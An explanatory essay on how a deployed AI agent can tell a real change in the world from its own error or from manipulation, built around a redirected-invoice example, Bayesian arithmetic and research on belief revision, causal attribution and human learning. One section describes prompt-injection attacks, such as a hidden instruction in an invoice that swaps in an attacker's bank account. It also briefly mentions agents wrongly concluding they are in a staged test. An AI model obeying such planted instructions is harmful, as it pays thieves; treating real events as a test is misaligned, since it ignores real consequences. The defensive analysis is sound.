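# How a deployed AI agent should tell a change in the world from its own error or from manipulation

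## Three explanations for an observation that does not fit

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone by taking actions and reading the results. It relies on beliefs about the world, such as which files exist, what a part costs, or who holds an office. An observation is a surprise if those beliefs gave it a low probability. Attribution means assigning probabilities to the possible causes of a surprise. These causes call for different responses, but the observations they produce often look the same.

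Suppose an agent that pays invoices for a manufacturer receives one in a known supplier's name. The goods came, the amount is right and the layout is familiar, but the bank account on the invoice differs from the one in the agent's records. The supplier may have changed banks, the record may have been wrong from the start, or the invoice may be fraudulent.

Vendor impersonation fraud is common. Nacha (2019), a US payments body, defines it as an unsolicited request, purportedly from a valid contractor, to update that contractor's payment information. Genuine changes of bank are also common. After California's financial regulator seized Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, companies that had banked there hurried to send their customers new payment details, as The Record reported in *Experts warn of scams tied to Silicon Valley Bank collapse*. According to McCreary, in *Be Alert to Scams Perpetrated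 by Cybercriminals*, fraudsters posed as former customers of the bank, quoted account numbers and the names of real employees, and asked for future payments to go to a different bank. They relied on the fact that clerks who knew the news had good reason to expect such a request.

### The three causes

It is easier to tell the causes apart if the agent checks the observation before the belief. Suppose the invoice is correct and the supplier does use the new account. Then the agent's belief is false. If the belief was true when the agent formed it, the cause is *world change*, however long the agent has held the outdated belief. If the belief was never true, the cause is *own error*. This includes errors the agent inherited, such as a digit that a clerk mistyped years ago, once the agent relies on them. Own error also covers surprises that arise because the agent misremembered, misread or miscalculated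 something. For example, an agent that takes the account number from the wrong line of the invoice may be surprised even though the invoice doesn't contradict its belief.

Now suppose the account does not belong to the supplier, and someone put it on the invoice to deceive whoever pays. This is *manipulation*, which means that someone produced or altered the observation to mislead or steer the agent. Most manipulation involves a falsehood, but a hidden command can steer an agent without one.

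Logicians distinguished a change in the world from an agent's own error long before anyone built agents on language models. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* (Friedman and Halpern, 1999) compares two operations from that literature. Belief revision selects which old beliefs to discard so that a new one fits. Belief update identifies what change in the world led to the new observation. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), an overview of the field, makes the same distinction, with revision assuming that the system being described has stayed the same and update assuming that it has changed.

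Friedman and Halpern showed that much of the difference lies in how one words the belief. "The supplier's account ends in 4417" tacitly refers to the present, while "On March 1 the supplier's account ended in 4417" refers to a fixed date. If the supplier changed banks in June, the dated sentence remains true and the agent only has to add a new one. If the clerk mistyped the number, both sentences are false. An agent that dates its facts can therefore record the two causes differently, while an agent with undated facts ends up with the same new number either way and no record of which happened.

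Sakama and Inoue (2002), in *An abductive framework for computing knowledge base updates*, conclude that new evidence alone cannot in general show whether the world has changed. In their example, a knowledge base contains the fact that a bird called Tweety has a broken wing, and a rule that birds with broken wings do not fly. Then someone sees Tweety flying. The wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken and the knowledge base was wrong from the start. Deleting the fact about the broken wing restores consistency in either case. To tell which happened, an agent needs further information, such as the date of the last examination or the vet's notes.

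Neither operation accounts for manipulation. Friedman and Halpern point out that both treat an observation as "minimally informative", meaning that it conveys only that its content should be believed. They call this a strong assumption, since most observations convey more. A trekker in Nepal who sees that it is raining in Boston learns about the weather, but also that cable television may have reached Nepal. Likewise, an invoice conveys an account number and provides evidence about who sent it, when and by what route. An agent that might be dealing with a thief needs to use that evidence as well as the account number.

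The causes can also combine. The bank failure was a real change that fraudsters could use as cover, and one security officer told The Record that attackers could be expected to impersonate suppliers, including those that had never banked there. News of the failure therefore made both genuine and forged notices more likely. The manipulation can also have happened long before the surprising observation. If a forged letter led to a false entry in the agent's records last year, an honest invoice this year will contradict it. The agent then needs to correct an entry that was never true and report the old fraud.

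Some observations are false by accident. A scanner reads a 1 as a 7, or the supplier's own bookkeeper pastes in the wrong number. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noisy inputs among the ordinary conditions of deployment, along with partial views of the environment and changes to an agent's tools in the middle of a task. An innocent faulty source is therefore a fourth possibility, and it can be very hard to tell from manipulation. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) simulated payments by agents, using failure rates and prices measured on real traffic. About a fifth of payments failed, agents retried 70% of those, and 65% of the retries paid twice with nobody cheating. The detector for duplicate charges caught every dishonest seller who exploited retries, but because it detects double payment and not intent, it also fired in 410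 of the 411 sessions where money went out twice by accident.

Agents sometimes propose another explanation, a *staged setting*, meaning an environment that somebody built to look real, such as a test or a simulation. It deserves separate treatment because it can lead an agent to conclude that its actions have no consequences, and agents have proposed it when the events were real.

### What each cause calls for

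The right response to a surprise depends on its cause, and each mistake about the cause does its own kind of damage. The table shows this for the invoice. "Channel" means the route by which an observation reaches the agent, which here is the email thread that brought the invoice.

| Actual cause | Response | Cost if taken for world change | Cost if taken for own error | Cost if taken for manipulation |
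|---|---|---|---|---|
| World change | Update the belief and what depends on it | – | The agent searches sound records for faults and may try to recover past payments that were correct | The agent withholds payment or pays a closed account, and reports an honest supplier |
| Own error | Correct the record and look for related mistakes | Future payments go right, but earlier misdirected payments and similar mistakes go unnoticed | – | The wrong record stays in use, and the agent casts suspicion on an honest supplier |
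| Manipulation | Distrust the channel and report it | The thief receives this payment and later ones | The agent overwrites a correct record, pays the thief and begins to doubt other correct records | – |

An agent that confuses a change in the world with its own error may still put the new account number in the file but miss other necessary corrections. If the supplier has moved its account, other payments may already be scheduled to the old one, and the agent has to update those too. If the old number was mistyped, the agent should check where earlier payments went and whether the same clerk or faulty import made other errors that day.

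Taking manipulation for a real change is the mistake with the best-documented losses. Vendor impersonation often begins with what the FBI calls business email compromise, in which criminals forge business email or take over a mailbox. Victims reported losing $3 billion to it in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, and only investment fraud cost more. Notch (2023) reminded companies in *Security PSA*, after the bank failure, that a firm that has paid a fraudster still owes its supplier.

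No comparable figure exists for the reverse mistake, refusing a genuine change of account, probably because nobody files a crime report about it. The mistake still does harm, even though it isn't counted. The supplier goes unpaid, sends reminders and perhaps stops deliveries. In March 2023, an agent that rejected every notice of a new account would have kept sending money to accounts that their owners were trying to leave.

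### Agents built on language models

The agents that now do such work run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. *Trustworthy agents*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person, whereas a chatbot replies and waits. Its *tools* are programs it can call to search the web, open a mailbox, query a database or send a payment. A deployed agent does this in real work, where its actions have effects outside a laboratory.

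A deployed agent draws on two kinds of information. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model learned in training and can recall without looking anything up. The *context* is the text in front of it during a task: instructions, messages, retrieved pages and tool results. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) treats the context as the agent's working memory, and parametric knowledge and anything the agent can retrieve from outside as its long-term memory. It also describes a monitoring step in which the agent compares the outcome it predicted with the outcome it got. If the agent makes this comparison, this is the step at which it notices a surprise.

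In the invoice example, the supplier record and the invoice both enter the model's context through tools, so the contradiction is between two texts in that context. Parametric knowledge still matters, because in a model that finished training before March 2023 it would include Silicon Valley Bank as a working bank, and the supplier's reason for leaving would seem rather odd.

Researchers use the term *knowledge conflict* for a contradiction between a model's parametric knowledge and its context, or between two sources in the context. *ConflictBank* (2024), a benchmark for these conflicts, distinguishes those caused by misinformation, change over time, and words with more than one meaning. These categories only partly match the three causes. Misinformation in *ConflictBank* includes both honest mistakes and lies, and an agent needs to respond differently to each. Misunderstanding an ambiguous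 word is a form of misreading, so it counts as the agent's own error.

The problem is acute for language-model agents, partly because the knowledge stored in their parameters stops growing when training ends. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a reliable cutoff of June 2026 for a model that Anthropic released that September and will retire no sooner than September 2027. By then the model's most recent knowledge will be more than a year old. Claude Haiku 4.5, still available when Fable 5.1 came out, had a cutoff of February 2025. Newer models help only for a while. The Claude models listed as current in Anthropic's *Models overview* in November 2026 all had a cutoff of June that year.

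A model may also fail to use the newer facts it has. Training text spans many years, and *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that a model can store the names of both the old and the new holder of a position and still answer with the old one. Four models gave outdated answers in about 4% to 10% of the cases where testing showed they could produce the newer fact. These errors also have combined causes, because the world changed and the agent failed to recall the newer fact.

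Developers tell a model about events after the end of its training data by writing them into its context. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted standing instructions for Claude Opus 5 that describe such events and tell the model not to deny them. He noted that an earlier Claude model had needed a similar correction because it would otherwise deny that Donald Trump was president. These corrections work because text in the context can override what the model learned in training, and attackers rely on the same behavior.

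Attackers can write much of what an agent reads. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write that adversaries are now "literally providing the observations." They contrast agents with fighter pilots, whose radar could be jammed but whose signals still had to obey physics. By contrast, anyone can write a web page or an email asserting anything, and an agent has to read such material to be useful.

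An attacker may plant *false content*, which is untrue or slanted information with no instruction in it, such as a forged account number. An attacker may also plant a *prompt injection*, which is a set of instructions placed in material the agent reads to make it act for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. This can work because a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a payment attack in which a hidden instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice makes an assistant replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's.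 An agent that guards only against planted instructions would miss an invoice that contains a forged account number but no instruction.

A human check could catch many of these cases, but companies increasingly let agents act without one. The agents that Srivastava and Paul studied make payments without a person confirming each one, and settled payments on the systems they measured cannot be reversed. The median payment was $0.007, and having a person review one cost 143 times as much as the payment. That expense is easy to justify for a large supplier invoice but not for most of the small surprises in an agent's working day, so the agent has to make the first judgement about their cause itself.

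## Weighing the three causes with probabilities

An agent that observes something unexpected can seldom be certain of the cause, but it can estimate how probable each cause is and revise those estimates as it learns more. To do this, it needs an account of how its belief and the observation came about.

### How the contradiction arises

In the past, the supplier used a particular bank account and a clerk recorded the number, so the past world produced the agent's belief. Today the supplier uses some account, probably the same one, and the agent receives an emailed invoice with an account number on it. The present world and the channel produce this observation. A diagram of these causes would have arrows from the past world to the belief and to the present world, and arrows from the present world and the channel to the observation.

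The two numbers will match if the clerk recorded the account correctly, the supplier has kept it, and the channel delivered what the supplier wrote. If they differ, at least one of these conditions is false. A bad record or a misreading is the agent's own error, a new account is a change in the world, and manipulation and innocent faults both affect the channel. The agent sees only its belief and the observation, not the supplier's real account, past or present, so it has to infer which condition is false.

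### What the size of a surprise shows

The usual measure is Shannon surprise, which *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) defines as the negative logarithm of the observation's probability under the agent's current model. With logarithms to base 2, an observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits.

That probability is a total over all the causes the agent considers:

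P(observation) = sum over causes of P(cause) × P(observation | cause)

The vertical bar means "given". A large surprise shows that something is wrong, but surprise depends only on the total, so it can't show which cause contributed most to that total. If a forged account number and a genuine new one each had a probability of 1 in 1,024, both produce exactly 10 bits of surprise.

High surprise doesn't always mean that something unusual has happened. If a million invoice numbers are equally likely, every invoice carries about 20 bits of surprise from its number alone. The score in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) avoids this by taking the negative logarithm of the chance of seeing anything at least as improbable as what was observed. All the invoice numbers are equally improbable, so that chance is 1 and the score is zero.

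Another measure, the Bayes Factor surprise in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022), is high when the agent's starting belief would have predicted an observation better than its current belief does. A high value is a useful sign that the agent should doubt what it has learned, but it doesn't identify the cause. A forged account number would also produce a high value, because the agent would have found the number less odd before it had any record of the supplier's account.

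### Bayes' rule for the causes

To get from a surprise to its cause, the agent has to keep the terms of the total apart. Bayes' rule does this:

P(cause | observation) = P(observation | cause) × P(cause) / P(observation)

P(cause) is the prior, the probability of the cause before the observation. P(observation | cause) is the likelihood, or how well the cause predicts what the agent saw. It's easiest to write the priors as odds, multiply each by its likelihood, and then divide each product by the total.

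Because the probabilities of competing causes must add up to 100%, evidence for one lowers the probability of the others. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. If the agent learns that the supplier's bank has closed, the closure could explain the new account number, so fraud becomes less likely. The drop may be small, since bank closures also attract fraudsters.

The invoice example shows how the arithmetic works. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that out of every six mismatches of this kind, four come from a real change of account, one from a wrong record and one from fraud. The real odds would depend on how often suppliers change banks, how careful the clerks are and how common fraud attempts are.

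| Evidence | Likelihood under world change, own error, fraud | World change | Own error | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account numbers differ | – | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| The email is urgent | 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 | 31% | 8% | 62% |
| The supplier confirms by phone | 0.95, 0.95, 0.02 | 77% | 19% | 3% |
| Earlier payments went through | 0.98, 0.05, 0.98 | 95% | 1% | 4% |

The email asks for payment today and threatens to stop deliveries. If 5% of honest emails about a new account and 40% of fraudulent ones are that urgent, the odds of 4:1:1 become 0.20:0.05:0.40. Dividing each by their total of 0.65 gives 31%, 8% and 62%, so fraud is now the most probable cause.

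The agent then has someone call the supplier on a number the company had before the email came, and the supplier confirms the new account. An honest supplier would almost always do so. A thief would also need to have taken over the supplier's phone, and in this example the chance of that is 2%. The confirmation therefore lowers the probability of fraud to 3%.

World change and own error are still at 4 to 1, because the supplier would confirm its account whether it had moved there last week or ten years ago. To separate them, the agent looks up past payments and finds that they reached the supplier at the old account. It would expect this under both world change and fraud, since in both cases the old number was right when the payments were made. If the number had been wrong from the start, the payments would probably have bounced or the supplier would have complained, so own error falls to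 1%. Fraud rises slightly only because own error has fallen, since the payment history doesn't distinguish fraud from world change.

### Choosing a check that separates the causes

A *discriminating check* is an action whose result is likely under one cause and unlikely under another. The ratio of the two likelihoods measures how well the check discriminates. For the phone call, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.02, or almost 48 to 1, between world change and fraud, but 1 to 1 between world change and own error. For the payment history, it is nearly 20 to 1 between world change and own error, and 1 to 1 between world change and fraud. An agent that needs to distinguish world change from both other causes has to make both checks, because a second phone call would not help distinguish it from own error.

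A good check is informative whatever the result. Suppose the supplier had denied the new account, and the likelihood of a denial was 0.98 under fraud and 0.05 under each of the other two causes. The probability of fraud would have risen from 62% to 97%.

By contrast, suppose the agent replies to the email and asks whether the new account is correct. An honest supplier would say yes, and so would a fraudster who controls the thread. The likelihood of a yes is about 0.95 under every cause, so the probabilities of the three causes stay at 31%, 8% and 62%. Ten more confirmations in the same thread wouldn't change them either, so an agent that grew more confident with each one would be making a mistake.

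Multiplying likelihoods step by step also assumes that, once the cause is fixed, one piece of evidence doesn't make another more or less likely. This assumption fails if the agent takes the phone number from the suspicious invoice. If the invoice is fraudulent, the thief who wrote it will also answer the phone, so the chance of a confirmation under fraud is closer to 0.95 than to 0.02, and the call adds almost no evidence.

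The result also depends on which causes the agent considers. If it leaves out fraud, the urgent email has no effect, and the agent stays 80% sure of a real change and 20% sure of a wrong record. If it leaves out a real change, the same email makes it 89% sure of fraud. In both cases the arithmetic is right, but the agent has given the missing cause's probability to the other two.

### When observation alone is not enough

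An agent can't tell two causes apart by observation if everything it can observe is equally probable under both. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so no amount of data changes the odds. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*. For example, watching the bird Tweety fly for another hour wouldn't show whether its wing had ever been broken.

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, worked out when a physical fault can be distinguished from an attacker's tampering with commands in machines that computers control over a network. Each cause can disturb the machine's state only in certain directions. In their simulation the state consists of two numbers, which an attack shifts in the ratio 3 to 2 and a fault in the ratio 2 to 5. Their method estimates the disturbance and measures whether it lies closer to the directions of an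 attack or those of a fault. It correctly identified one simulated attack and one simulated fault, although for the fault its estimate took 0.2 seconds to settle before it gave the right answer.

The method fails if an attack can produce exactly the same disturbance as a fault. Roy and Dey call this a fault-mimicking attack, and no analysis of the measurements will expose it. They also assume that the attacker leaves the sensors alone and that a fault and an attack never happen together. Neither assumption is safe for an agent that reads email, which serves as its sensor and which the attacker may have written.

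The content of an observation is therefore weak evidence when an attacker could have chosen it. In the invoice example, urgent wording pointed to fraud only because thieves used it more often than honest suppliers did. Suppose thieves notice this and start writing calm emails as often as honest suppliers do. Wording then carries no information, and a calm email should leave the probability of fraud at 17%. An agent that still used the old likelihoods would lower it to 11%, which would help the thief.

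When an agent can't identify the cause by observation alone, it can take an action whose outcome depends on the cause. For example, it might send one cent to the new account, then ask the supplier over a trusted line whether the money arrived. If the account belongs to a thief, the cent won't appear in the supplier's books, whatever he writes in his emails.

An independent channel works for the same reason, as long as one attacker could not have influenced both routes. A phone number in an email signature belongs to the same channel as the email, even though a phone call feels like a separate source. A number the company has used for years is much harder for the thief to control.

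### Attributing a change in many observations

So far the agent has had one invoice to explain. Now suppose mismatches become twice as common in a month, and the company wants to know whether more suppliers are changing banks, clerks are making more mistakes, or more thieves are writing to it. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) developed a formal method for such questions. They had in mind businesses such as a retailer whose stock levels shift when demand, supply and forecasting software all change at once.

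Their method starts with a causal graph, which is a diagram like the one described earlier, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Each variable has a *mechanism*, meaning its probability distribution given its direct causes. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values:

P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | its causes) × … × P(Xn | its causes)

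If the joint distribution has changed, at least one mechanism must have changed. Budhathoki and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and old distributions give to the same events. This measure is useful here because the divergence of the joint distribution is the sum of the divergences of the mechanisms, and a mechanism that has stayed the same contributes zero.

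Usually, though, someone wants to explain a change in a single number, and the effect of each mechanism on that number depends on which others have already changed. Suppose a company spent $1,000 a month on a part, buying 100 at $10 each. Now it buys 150 at $12 and spends $1,800. If the price changes first, it accounts for $200 of the rise and the quantity for $600. If the quantity changes first, it accounts for $500 and the price for $300. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders, so it assigns $250 to the price and $550 to the quantity.

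The method's assumptions are demanding. The user has to know the causal graph, and the graph must stay the same while the mechanisms change. Each variable, given its direct causes, must be independent of everything that isn't one of its effects. The mechanisms must be able to change separately, and the user needs data from both before and after the change. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), which describes the method again five years later, still assumes that the graph is correct. Budhathoki and colleagues explain that several graphs can fit the same observations equally well, and that choosing between them may take domain knowledge or a controlled experiment.

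Chance differences between the samples also cause errors. Even if nothing has changed, two samples will give slightly different estimates of a mechanism, and the method will attribute the difference to a change in that mechanism. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore add a statistical test of whether each mechanism changed. In simulations where they knew the right answer, a linear model that matched the simulated system came close to that answer with samples of 500. A more flexible model did worse, and its errors grew with the size of the change.

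The method's stated scope excludes adversarial interference, because an adversary can alter the joint distribution in any way, not only by replacing one mechanism and leaving the rest intact. The method could help the company explain a rise in mismatches due to ordinary causes, but it offers no guarantee if a thief is shaping the data.

Explaining a single surprising observation requires a different version of this method. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) scores each variable by how unexpected its value is given the values of its direct causes, then uses Shapley values to estimate how much each variable that led to an outlier contributed to it. It also assumes that the causal graph is known. To apply the score to one invoice, the agent would have to know which account the supplier really uses, which is what the phone call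 is meant to establish.

### How people attribute surprises

People often do a simpler version of this task. Pulcu and Browning, in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, give the example of a slow drive to work. The driver should take the same route tomorrow if the delay came from a broken-down lorry, but consider another if road works have begun. Psychologists have studied how people tell such one-off events from lasting changes for decades. The lasting change corresponds to world change, while the one-off event is more like an innocent faulty source, since it is a misleading observation that nobody planned.

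The more reliable a source has been, the more a single surprise should count. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, modelled a task in which colored arrows appear before a light comes on at the left or right. One color predicts the side, though not perfectly, and the experimenter can switch to another color without warning. After a wrong prediction, the observer has to decide whether the arrow missed by chance or the predictive color has changed. In their model, the observer should assume a change if u is greater than e / (0.5 + e), where e is the estimated rate at which the arrow misleads and u is the observer's doubt that the color is still the right one. This threshold is about 2% for an arrow that misleads 1% of the time and about 38% for one that misleads 30% of the time.

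Yu and Dayan simulated this task and compared simpler versions of the model with earlier experiments. In one experiment, rats had to notice that the cues in a maze had changed from spatial to visual. Rats given a drug that raises norepinephrine, the brain chemical that the model links to u, learned the new cues faster. The model reproduces this result, but it also implies that the same rats would do worse when they should ignore a surprise.

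In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019), 39 participants moved a shield around a circle to block balls from a hidden cannon. In one condition, the cannon held its aim between occasional swings to a new one, which had an average chance of 14% per shot. In the other, its aim drifted slowly, and 14% of the balls landed anywhere on the circle. A ball far from the shield was equally surprising in both conditions, but it helped predict where the next would land only in the first. Participants moved the shield further in response to surprising balls when the cannon could swing, and less when stray balls were common. Averaged over both conditions, surprise had no consistent effect on how much they learned.

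The researchers also recorded the P300, an electrical signal that the brain produces about 300 milliseconds after an event. It grew with surprise in both conditions. A larger P300 went with more learning when the cannon could swing and with less when stray balls were common, which suggests that the brain registers the surprise first and then works out how much to learn from it. But Nassar and colleagues had told participants which condition they were in and had let them practise with the cannon visible. The experiment therefore shows that people can use knowledge of the likely cause, but not that they can discover the cause unaided.

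Discovering it is harder, as Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, explain. Frequent real change and noisy observations both make outcomes less predictable. They call for opposite responses, as one can see from the learning rate, the fraction of each error by which a learner should correct its estimate:

learning rate = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

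Here w is the learner's uncertainty about the true value, v measures how much that value changes between observations, and s measures the noise. If w and v are 1 and s is 2, the learner should correct half of each error. Raising v to 4 increases the fraction to 71%, while keeping v at 1 and raising s to 8 lowers it to 20%.

An agent needs a series of outcomes to separate v from s. A real change persists, so neighboring outcomes resemble each other, whereas noise makes them vary more from one to the next. Piray and Daw built a model that estimates both from the series, then disabled each half in turn. Without a way to represent noise, the model mistook noise for change and learned faster when it should have slowed down. Without a way to represent change, it made the reverse mistake. In the invoice example, leaving out fraud caused the same kind of failure by making the agent too sure of an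 honest explanation.

The evidence on whether people can tell change from noise is mixed. Pulcu and Browning had 70 people choose between shapes whose wins and losses varied because of change, noise or both. Participants learned faster when there was more change, as they should, but didn't consistently learn more slowly when there was more noise. An ideal statistical model behaved like them once the researchers made its estimates of change and noise coarser, so participants may have been reasoning sensibly from poor estimates. By contrast, *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity* (2024) reports two large experiments in which people separated change from noise using only the outcomes.

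The largest study also helps to explain the disagreement. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, asked 2,532 people to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird that moved about, while wind blew the bags off course. On average, participants learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger, but individuals differed widely. By strict criteria, 526 people responded correctly to both, 349 treated wind as movement, 315 treated movement as wind, and 1,342 fitted none of these groups. Everyone knew from the story about the bird and the wind that there were two causes to consider, which may have made the task easier than choosing between abstract shapes.

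None of these tasks involves the agent's own error. The closest work on that cause is about movement. In *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization*, Berniker and Kording (2008) imagine someone who throws a stone with the right hand and sees it fall short. Either the stone is heavier than expected or the arm is weaker. If the stone is heavier, the thrower should adjust with either hand, but only for that stone. If the arm is weaker, the thrower should adjust every throw with that arm and none with the left. Switching hands can therefore tell the two causes apart, because only what the thrower has learned about the world should carry over to the other hand.

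They built a Bayesian model that attributes part of each error to the body and part to the world, and compared it with published experiments. In one set, people reached for targets in a rotating room, which pushed their arms sideways. After they had adapted and the room had stopped, they reached with the other arm, which went slightly off course as if countering a push that was no longer there. The model predicted these movements with an average error of 3.8 mm, against 10.0 mm for a version that attributed errors only to the world and 16.7 mm for one that attributed them only to the body. The model fitted best with the body set to vary more than the world, which meant attributing more of the error to the body.

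The support is weaker in another set of experiments, in which people reached with a weight strapped to one arm and then to the other. The full model's error was only slightly lower than the world-only version's, at 16.5 mm compared with 17.3 mm. Berniker and Kording also chose the balance between body and world to suit the data, and they had to simulate a room turning five times as fast as the real one to get realistic effects. The results are consistent with the idea that people divide blame between themselves and the world, but they don't establish how people do it.

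None of these studies has an adversary, so the comparison with a deployed agent doesn't extend to manipulation. The wind's effect on the coins and the cannon's aim aren't chosen to mislead the participant, but a forger can choose false details to mislead an agent. In Piray and Daw's model, persistence distinguishes a real change from noise, so a thief who puts the same false account number on five invoices in a row can make it look like a real change.

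## Checking whether the world has changed

An agent is surprised only if it observes something that contradicts its belief, and often it has no obvious reason to look. Suppose someone asks for a five-day itinerary in Normandy. The Bayeux Tapestry Museum is normally an obvious stop, but it is closed until October 2027. The request doesn't mention the museum, so an agent that knows it from training may recommend it without reading about the closure. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) when given such a request with search turned on. When asked whether the museum would be open, the same model found the closure and suggested alternatives.

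### Changes the agent doesn't look for

Phukan and colleagues built a benchmark from such pairs of questions. It covers public figures who died or left office between February and June 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. A direct question asks about the change itself, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare is alive. (He died on March 5.) An indirect question asks for recommendations that the change should affect, such as veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a book. The researchers kept an indirect question for a model only if that model recommended the person in all three of its answers with search turned off. If the model left the person out once it could search, it had probably found the news.

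They tested eight models that were at the frontier earlier in 2026. At high reasoning effort, nearly every combination of model and search tool answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect questions, accuracy with the developers' own search tools was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. The drops for people who had left office were smaller, at 15.0 and 18.7 points, perhaps because models are more inclined to check a fact that changes routinely.

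To find out why the models failed, Phukan and colleagues also ran them with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, the model ran no search that could have revealed the death in at least 75% of its failures on questions involving a death. Claude Opus 4.7 did not search at all for 23% of these questions at high effort, but it got 78% right when it searched at least twice. GPT-5.4 answered 35.5% correctly at low effort and 94.5% at high effort, where it almost always searched. Across the models, higher effort reduced failures without a relevant search by 28.9 percentage points and raised accuracy by 28.1, so nearly all the improvement came from running relevant searches.

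The instructions in these runs already gave the date and the model's knowledge cutoff, and told the model to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. These instructions didn't help when a model failed to notice that a request for a foreword was time-sensitive.

Telling the agent to verify everything would probably help, but it would require many checks. An agent that recommends a speaker assumes, without saying so, that the speaker is alive, so it would first have to list its assumptions. It would then have to check each one for every candidate, and start again for every replacement. Phukan and colleagues suggest that an agent should instead consider both how likely a fact is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. It needs both because a given speaker is unlikely to have died in the past few months, but the recommendation is worthless if they have.

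Even an agent that chooses its checks well can only test the assumptions it thinks of. Phukan and colleagues imagine a drought that drives the animals out of a wildlife reserve. An agent planning a safari might confirm that the reserve is open and recommend it without checking whether the animals are still there.

### How likely a fact is to have changed

An agent can estimate the chance of a change from how often facts of the same kind change. If they change at an average rate r, the chance that one has changed after time t is:

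P(changed) = 1 − exp(−rt)

Here exp(−rt) is the chance that no change has happened. A post that people hold for four years on average changes hands at a rate of 0.25 per year. After 18 months, rt is 0.375 and the chance that someone new holds the post is 31%. If the agent remembers who held twelve such posts, and they change independently, the chance that all twelve people still hold them is exp(−4.5), or about 1%. The agent is therefore almost certainly wrong about at least one post, even though it is probably right about any given one. A person's birthplace has a rate of zero because it can't change.

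The time t runs from the date the information was last known to be true. For a web page, that is the date of the page or earlier, even if the agent read it this morning. For parametric knowledge, the agent seldom knows the date, but it can't be later than the knowledge cutoff. Counting from the cutoff therefore gives the shortest possible time and tends to underestimate the chance of a change.

The agent can estimate the rate from its own records. Suppose 20 of a company's 400 suppliers change their bank account in a typical year, a rate of 5% a year. An account number the company confirmed 18 months ago then has a 7% chance of being outdated. If an invoice shows a different number, the agent can use 7% as its prior probability that the supplier has changed accounts.

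The formula assumes a constant rate, so a change is equally likely at any moment. This assumption fails for elected posts, which mostly change hands after elections, so the electoral calendar is a better guide than an average rate. The risk of death rises with age, so an average rate for all public figures is too low for a 90-year-old. Events can also raise a rate suddenly. In the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, a supplier that had banked there was far more likely to change its bank account than in an ordinary week.

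Changes are also not always independent. A new government may replace twelve ministers on the same day. This makes the chance that at least one of the twelve posts has changed lower than the formula gives, but if one has changed, most of the others probably have too. An agent that discovers one such change should check the related facts, even if it had no reason to doubt them.

A fact can also change back. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a fact as drifted if the right answer today differs from the right one at the model's knowledge cutoff. If a minister resigned after the cutoff and later returned to the same post, the post has changed hands twice but the fact has not drifted. For facts that often change back, the formula overstates the chance that the agent's belief is now false.

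### Knowing today's date

The agent needs today's date to work out t. A language model has no clock, so the date has to come from its context. A model that assumes today's date is when its training data ends will underestimate how much has changed, and some chatbots have denied real news for this reason.

Developers usually write the date into the model's standing instructions, but van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that this updates only part of what the model has learned about time. They measured which year a model treats as current in two ways. For the *declarative* year, they asked the model what year it was. For the *associative* year, they gave it sentence openings such as "In 2019 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. The associative year is the first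 year for which the past tense is less probable. In 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, it was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

The researchers then tried to change both the year a model stated and the verb tenses it used. They told models that the current year was 1900, then 1901, and so on up to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model, which they had trained with a dated instruction of this kind, stated the requested year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Whichever year they gave it, its tenses still switched somewhere between 2019 and 2030.

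The two years can differ because a model learns them at different stages of training. The associative year comes from the first and longest stage, in which the model is trained on a vast number of sentences that pair years with tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues traced the computation and found that the model retrieves the tense from the year much as it recalls a fact. The declarative year comes from later training on instructions and answers, when the model can learn to read the year from its prompt. A prompt can therefore change the year the model states without affecting the older associations. Editing the model's weights changed either year, but no single edit changed both.

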